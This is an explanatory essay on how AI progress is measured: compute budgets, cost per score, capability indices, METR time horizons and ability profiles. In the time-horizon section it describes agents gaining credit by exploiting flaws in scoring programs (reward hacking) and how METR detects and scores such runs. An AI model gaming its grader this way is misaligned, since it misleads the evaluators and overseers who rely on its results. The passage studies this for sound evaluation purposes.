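A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest human cost the ranking of the two models reverses. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on the runs, so it depends on extending the agent's curve past the data.

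METR also counted costs differently for humans and agents. Experiments on 32 rented processors made up about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but METR left computing out of the human curve because contributors said they had spent little on it. Including it would make human progress look more expensive and the agents' horizons somewhat longer. The results also don't cover the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

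### What larger budgets reveal

Test-time compute is the computation a model does while working on a task, as opposed to during training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how scores change with it. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness for all of them.

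Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. The harness summarised older material when the conversation grew long, and it let the model submit up to 999 answers. On four benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of those answers was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. This is more lenient than most real use. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

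The table compares the largest budget that testers usually allow on each benchmark with the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
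| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and the study less than doubled it. On HealthBench, increasing the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain came from only twelve tasks and varied a good deal.

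AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, much larger than the gain in the table. It measures from a budget of 1 million tokens, whereas the table measures from the top of the usual range. A claim about whether extra compute helps with programming is therefore incomplete without the starting budget.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the tester told the model whether each one was correct, but only 9.3 points when the tester didn't. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback.

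The way an agent divides its budget also affects its score, so two testers who allow the same number of tokens can get different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 41.7% when the models put the whole budget into one long attempt and 60.6% when they split it between ten separate attempts and needed only one to succeed. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with it.

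### How newer models use a larger budget

A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more reliably, or needs fewer tokens. To separate these effects, McFadyen and colleagues used the five benchmarks above and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks from earlier AISI tests. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts.

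Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks. They also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

This comparison could hide real savings, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens. The researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern held. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably, which supports METR's doubts about using the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score as the only measure of progress.

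*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier cybersecurity tests that AISI carried out with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations of AI models. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and the models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many such attempts are repeated on many tasks.

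The budget can change how fast AI appears to improve. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

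Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, though individual tasks vary widely. In one simulated cyber attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. As models become able to do longer tasks, a budget that was once sufficient becomes too small to measure their progress fully.

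Higher budgets are not always better value, however. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In the invented example, agent B costs $3.33 per success with a $1 budget and $125 with a $100 budget. But B may solve the same easy tasks every time it has $1 to spend, and then more $1 attempts would not solve the others. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult cyber tasks, cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very small budgets produced few successes, and very large ones probably prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

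### Cheaper capability and more expensive records

The price of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + ε

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time and ε is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to see. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score.

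Among models with the best available combinations of price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it comes from 13 data points and has a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32, so prices may have risen.

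The rate also depends on which score one holds fixed, so no single figure describes the falling price of AI. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell about 31-fold a year for models in the highest score band but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The cost of matching an old score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. For example, if the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the last.

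Some of the progress in benchmark scores reflects higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly gain in the logit of the score fell from 1.30 to 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher prices. The reduction was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Controlling for price made no difference when the sample was limited to the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of price and time reliably.

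### Counting every resource

Counting only the money and tokens spent when an AI system is used leaves out many of the resources it needs. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage et al., 2018) lists eight: data, knowledge, software, hardware, manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. Manipulation means human work on the system, such as teaching a robot. Some resources fit more than one category, such as labelled data, which could count as data or as manipulation. The researchers don't think this matters as long as every resource is counted somewhere.

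A user who can say how much each resource and each gain in performance is worth can combine them in a utility function:

U(ψ, r₁, r₂, …, r₈) → u

Here ψ is performance, r₁ to r₈ are the amounts of the eight resources, and u is the overall value to the user. In the simplest case, the value is the benefit of the performance minus the cost of each resource:

U = B(ψ) − Σ C_x(r_x)

For example, suppose money is the only resource and agents A and B can each run on a budget of either $1 or $100. If a solved task is worth $10, A with $1 is the best choice, because it brings in $5 on average and costs $1. If a solved task is worth $1,000, B with $100 is best, with an average net value of $700 compared with $499 for A with $1. B with $100 becomes the best choice once a solved task is worth more than $330.

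METR describes a similar calculation that turns value back into a score. The result is the score a free agent would need to be worth as much to the user as the actual agent at its best budget. For tasks worth $1,000, that score is 70% for B and 49.9% for A.

### Progress as an expanding front

Users value the same resources differently, so one utility function can't serve them all. A large company may pay for much more computing to get a small improvement that a start-up may have no use for. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore also use the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats. One system beats another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

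Agent A with $1 beats agent B with $1 because it scores higher for the same money, and B with $100 beats A with $100 for the same reason. The front in this example therefore consists of A with $1 and B with $100, and we can identify it without knowing what a solved task is worth. A new agent that scored 60% for $10 would expand the front without setting a record. An agent that scored 45% for $10 would not expand it, because A scores higher with only $1.

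In this framework, any expansion of the front counts as progress if some known group of users values it. A system that matches the old record with less data or less human help is an advance, although a chart of the highest scores would not show it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also give credit to some methods slightly below the front, because a flexible method may let users easily trade one resource for another, and an unusual one may become important if the dominant approach stalls.

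Drawing straight lines between the systems on a front can be misleading. Someone who uses one system for half the work and another for the rest gets roughly the average of their performance, but may have to pay the full cost of creating both.

### Costs over a system's life

The number of users affects which system is cheapest. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divide the total cost into a one-off cost of conceiving and producing the system, C, and a further cost for each application or user, Cʲ:

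total cost = C + Σⱼ₌₁ⁿ Cʲ

Their example is speech recognition, where early systems needed hours of adjustment for each user and later ones worked for anyone. Suppose an early system costs $1 million to develop and $50 to adjust for each user, while a general one costs $2 million and $10 per user. The general system is cheaper overall if it has more than 25,000 users. As the number of users grows, the average cost per user approaches the cost of adjustment alone, so it can be worth spending more at the start to make a system general.

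Some burdens fall on people who never agreed to them. Companies that replaced call-centre staff with automated menus saved on wages, but their customers lost time and got frustrated. The companies could record a gain even though callers were worse off.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied their framework to DeepMind's board-game systems. AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master played Go and learned partly from human players. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without records of human games, and AlphaZero used a similar method for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese game related to chess).

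The researchers compared the five systems on playing strength, computation and human input. They measured strength by Elo rating, a scale based on results against other players, and human input by the Elo rating of the players the system learned from. To compare computation across different chips, they used rough equivalents, such as counting one of Google's second-generation AI chips as 36 graphics processors. They left out software and knowledge of the game because some papers on the systems gave too little information.

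AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the front. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Fan on all three dimensions, since it played better, used less computation and needed no human games. AlphaZero was not on the front, but its position is uncertain because the researchers could only partly estimate its rating.

They still regarded AlphaZero as a breakthrough because it could play three games, while earlier systems could play only one. Their chart had no dimension for generality. If it had included the number of games a system can learn, AlphaZero would have been on the front, because none of the other systems could learn as many. The life-cycle formula also favors AlphaZero, because its developers could spread the cost of one method over three games.

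Adding dimensions also makes the front less selective, because each one gives every system another chance to beat its rivals at something. With enough dimensions, almost any system will be on the front. Calling AlphaZero an advance therefore depends on judging that generality is worth counting, and the chart can't show whether it is.

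## One agent tested on many tasks

AlphaZero was considered an advance because it could learn three games, which a score in one game can't show. To measure generality, researchers have to test one agent on many tasks and combine the results. Every way of combining them requires assumptions about which tasks count and how much, so two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same scores.

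Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the most common method as a weighted average over all the tasks μ in a set M:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the agent, R(π, μ) is its score on task μ, E is the average over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose an agent scores 90%, 90% and 30% on three tasks. With equal weights, its average is 70%. If the third task gets two thirds of the weight, it falls to 50%. A cautious buyer might ignore the average and look at the worst result, 30%.

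### Tests of tasks and tests of abilities

Brundage drew on Hernández-Orallo's distinction between tests of a specific task and tests of a general ability, which a system could apply to unfamiliar tasks. Hernández-Orallo argues that specialised systems need task tests and general systems need ability tests.

A good result on a task can reflect the skill of the people who built the system. In his view, the research team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine. He makes a similar point about competitions between planning programs. The programs solve planning problems but can't recognise when some other problem calls for planning, so researchers have to add a planning module where it is useful.

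Ability tests are harder to design, because a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that used a separate routine for each of several familiar kinds of IQ question. Hernández-Orallo reports that it averaged 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average, with scores from 59 to 112.5. Its makers insisted that it was not intelligent. A person who does well on these questions usually reasons well elsewhere too, but there was no reason to expect that of the program. When a language model passes an exam written for people, it is similarly unclear whether the exam measures the same ability in the model.

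### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided human tests altogether. They defined an agent's universal intelligence as its performance across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An environment μ is anything in which an agent can act and receive rewards, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The formula is again the weighted average, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight.

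Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth, so the simplest environments dominate the sum. The weights need to be unequal because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method can beat any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Hernández-Orallo thinks weights that favour simple environments are more realistic, because physical laws and living things generate the problems that agents face, which have more structure than random ones.

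He also lists several difficulties with the measure. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so a real test has to approximate it. In many environments all agents score the same or get stuck after a few steps. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. The formula also does not account for how long the agent takes.

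Brundage objected that the measure counts environments without economic relevance. An agent could score highly by mastering many tiny, abstract environments and still be unable to keep a company's accounts. Legg and Hutter meant their definition to be independent of human purposes, so the objection doesn't refute it. But a study of unemployment, one of Brundage's examples, needs different weights, such as the hours people spend on each kind of work.

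Complexity can still help grade individual questions by difficulty. In the C-test, an agent continues series of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and researchers calculate the difficulty of each series from the program that generates it. People did worse on the series with higher calculated difficulty. But few practical tasks are generated by a short program, so most current measures infer difficulty from data, either how other AI models score or how long people take.

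### A score inferred from many benchmarks

Average scores are comparable only if the agents took the same tests. In November 2026 OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and put Astra 5.5 points ahead. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Claude's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The mismatch is much worse between models released several years apart. Nobody ran most old models on today's benchmarks, and new models answer nearly everything on the old benchmarks correctly.

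Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this problem with a latent score, a number that nobody observes directly but that researchers infer from the pattern of results. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is high when a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

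An invented example shows how one model can link two benchmarks. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both slopes are 1. Model X was tested only on the easy benchmark, Z only on the hard one, and Y on both. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | (12%) |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | (95%) | 50% |

X's 73% on the easy benchmark corresponds to a capability of 1, and Y's 88% corresponds to 2. Y's 27% on the hard benchmark means that its capability is 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Z scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. Z is the most capable of the three, even though X's only score is 23 points higher than Z's.

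Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted the actual scores most closely. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, o1's is 2.28 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

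Epoch AI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. An ECI value is meaningful only relative to other values, and it can change when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores have not. Epoch AI estimates an ECI of 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so it is not certain that o3 ranks higher.

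### What the index assumes

Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the invented example, capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the easy benchmark, so the formula turns equal steps in capability into smaller and smaller gains in score. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the index's intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase as going from 85 to 100. A different curve could change the distances between models without changing their order.

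The spacing matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models, and the fitted rate of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

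The choice of models also affects estimates of Anthropic's progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the increase, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and the rate otherwise stayed the same. The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from unreleased Anthropic models.

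The choice of benchmarks plays the same role here as the weights in Hernández-Orallo's average. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are because few models have done well on them. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

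### Whether one factor explains most of the differences

The index gives each model one capability number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people in 1904. Their scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the correlation. One general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores.

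AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Even at a correlation of 0.73, two models picked at random will swap places between two benchmarks about 23% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve.

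Some of the correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages. Suppose two old models score 10% and 20% on one benchmark, and two new models score 80% and 90%. On a second benchmark, the old models score 20% and 10%, and the new ones score 90% and 80%. The order within each generation is reversed, yet the rank correlation over all four models is 0.6. Epoch AI acknowledges that sparse data from a wide range of years will raise correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A buyer choosing between this month's models should therefore expect less agreement between benchmarks than the median suggests.

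Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of all the benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares the size of these components with those in random data of the same shape. One component was large, the second was borderline significant, and the others were no larger than chance would produce. Models that score highly on the second component are good at acting over many steps but weak at vision and mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because the profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

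Ho and colleagues found signs of the same specialisation in their own model's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. The predictions were generally good, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These tests are generous, however, because the model had been fitted to the same scores.

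Other analyses of language models have found different numbers of factors, depending on which models and tests they include. In 2023, Ilic found a single general factor, while another analysis found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Together, these results support the claim that one factor explains most of the differences between language models on existing benchmarks, at least among models released over several years. They are weaker evidence about rival models released around the same time, and no evidence about abilities that benchmarks seldom test.

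A common factor also doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Training a larger model on more data tends to improve most of its scores at once, so the factor may partly reflect the scale of training. Separate abilities could then improve together without depending on one another.

### Time horizon

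The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The result is in minutes or hours, which is easier to interpret than a capability score of 2.65.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it makes the measurement. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. With the logarithm of task length on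 the horizontal axis, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon when β is small.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply a β of about 0.58. The resulting curve gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task. It also gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is far shorter than the tasks that determine the fit. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be highly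 sensitive to a few broken ones.

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always solves half of the tasks that take people two hours, or that it solves each of them half the time. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these cases. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

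Each task has to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. METR means something more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

Cheating can change the result a great deal. An agent may get credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keywords to search for such "reward hacks", and human reviewers then decide the scores. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks an agent succeeds without cheating in a third of its runs, fails in a third and cheats in a third. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes the runs with cheating, and 67% if cheating counts as success. With the β of Claude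 Opus 4.5, the corresponding horizons are about 2.4, 8 and 26 hours.

Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding the run assumes that the agent would otherwise have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs. A reported horizon should therefore come with the rule for scoring cheating and the number of runs it affected.

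### The limits of METR's tasks

A test can measure an agent's time horizon only if some tasks are too hard for it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could establish an upper limit, and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval is so wide that it is unclear how much of the jump was real.

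METR could give only a lower limit for an early version of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had already described the task set as nearly saturated in a progress report for February. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A chart that stops rising at 16 hours would therefore not show that agents have stopped improving.

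Adding tasks causes a different problem because it changes what the horizon measures. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. That raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The original and expanded sets share many tasks, so a completely new selection could change the estimate more. In March, METR corrected a further mistake in its calculations.

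The most common objection is that the tasks don't resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers the human sample too small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as real-time coordination. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task exceeded 8, whereas they rated writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but their performance improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks.

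The time horizon agrees well with the latent score. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

METR's measure gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. A general factor estimated from benchmark scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a single benchmark typically explained 62%. This is better evidence for a general factor than its fit to the benchmarks themselves, but METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which benchmarks also commonly cover.

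Neither measure predicts performance on ordinary work as well. Naam compares horizons estimated from the ECI with internal data from two AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. The estimated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of that gap probably arises because METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, and the messiness of real work is a plausible cause. The comparison depends on how the companies judged success, so the direction of the gap is more certain than the exact ratios.

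### Profiles of abilities

A researcher who doubts that one number is enough can report a profile of separate scores for each ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes such a profile for judging how close a system is to artificial general intelligence. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

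Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have learned the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Last, they calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a serious weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks.

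Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for the whole range of abilities. They find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also argue that earlier proposals for measuring progress towards general intelligence, including *A Definition of AGI* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people.

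Percentiles are easy to understand, but they can't measure progress beyond the human range. A system that already outperforms 99% of people can improve enormously without its percentile changing much. The approach also has the same problem as the 2003 IQ program, because a task that isolates memory in people may not isolate it in a machine. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI systems and that these systems may have abilities people lack.

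Another way to build a profile is to rate the tasks. Suppose raters score each task from 0 to 5 for how much reasoning, memory and specialist knowledge it demands. For each ability, a researcher can then estimate the level of demand at which an agent succeeds half the time, much as METR does with task length. If an agent reaches level 4 for reasoning but only level 2 for memory, the profile helps explain why it fails an otherwise simple task that involves a long list of names. But if every task that demands a lot of memory also demands a lot of reasoning, a researcher can't tell which ability the agent lacks.

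Some of the single-number methods can also produce a partial profile. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. METR found that horizons in different fields grow at similar exponential rates but have very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

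### Two agents with the same average

A hypothetical example shows what an average can hide. Agents M and N were tested on all ten faculties, and their scores are percentiles in the human sample.

| | Agent M | Agent N |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and social cognition | 70 each | 10 each |
| The other eight faculties | 70 each | 85 each |
| Average of all ten | 70 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 10 |

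The averages are equal only because N's two weak faculties have a fifth of the total weight. If their combined weight is w, N's average is 85 − 75w, while M's is always 70. N leads by 77.5 to 70 for a job that gives them a tenth of the weight, and M leads by 70 to 47.5 for a job that gives them half. Existing benchmarks cover learning and social cognition poorly, so an index built from those benchmarks would probably put N well ahead.

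METR suggests that an overall pass rate could be an adequate summary if every task is equally valuable or if all agents find the same tasks hard. M and N do not meet the second condition, because tasks that require learning are among the hardest for N but no harder than others for M. For current language models, the strong general factor suggests that the second condition holds approximately on existing benchmarks, with exceptions such as the contrast between Claude and Gemini.

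For some jobs no weighted average is suitable, because strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. A customer-service agent has to learn a company's changing rules and deal with upset customers, however well it reasons. M might manage this, but N probably couldn't. If N's developers raised its eight strong faculties from 85 to 95, its average would rise from 70 to 78, but it would still be unable to do the job.

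## Many specialised systems, and joining them together

Agent N could still be useful in customer service if another system dealt with the upset customers. To measure what AI systems can do between them, researchers record the highest score that any system reaches on each task. If s(a, i) is the score of system a on task i, the per-task best score is:

best(i) = maxₐ s(a, i)

The average of these scores over a set of tasks describes the field as a whole, and it can be much higher than any single system's average.

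### Why the per-task average is higher

Suppose a general system scores 70 on each of three tasks. Three specialised systems score 95, 90 and 85 on their own tasks, and each scores 20 on the other two.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General system | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Specialist A | 95 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Specialist B | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43 |
| Specialist C | 20 | 20 | 85 | 42 |
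| Per-task best | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |

The best single system averages 70, and the highest scores on each task average 90. The second average can never be lower than the first, because the highest score on each task is at least as high as the best single system's score on that task. The two averages are equal only if one system leads, or ties for the lead, on every task.

The per-task best score is the highest score any system has achieved on a task, so a new system can raise it but never lower it. Some of the rise may be luck. Suppose that ten systems all have a true score of 70, but a single test typically misses the true score by about 3 points. The highest of the ten results will then be about 74.6 on average. Testers can remove this bias by retesting the top-scoring system on new questions and using that score instead.

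The per-task average also depends on users knowing which system to choose. If a program called a router assigns each task to a specialist, the average score is 90 when the router chooses correctly and 20 when it doesn't. The router needs to choose correctly more than 71% of the time to beat the general system. That is easy if the tasks are chess and translation, but harder if the router has to decide whether a customer's message is a billing question or a complaint.

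### From three tasks to one job

Suppose a job requires all three tasks, and treat each score as the chance of success. If successes are independent, the general system completes 0.70³ = 34% of jobs. The specialists complete 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 73%, provided nothing goes wrong when one passes its work to the next.

Errors often occur when one system hands work to another. One system may report a sum in thousands of dollars and the next may read it as dollars. If a job has two handoffs that each succeed with probability h, the specialists complete 0.727h² of the jobs. They lose their lead over the general system once h falls below about 69%.

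Longer jobs need more reliable handoffs between specialists. If each specialist succeeds at its task 90% of the time and the general system succeeds at each task 70% of the time, then to match the general system, each handoff must work 69% of the time in a three-task job and 76% in a ten-task job. The requirement approaches 78% as jobs get longer.

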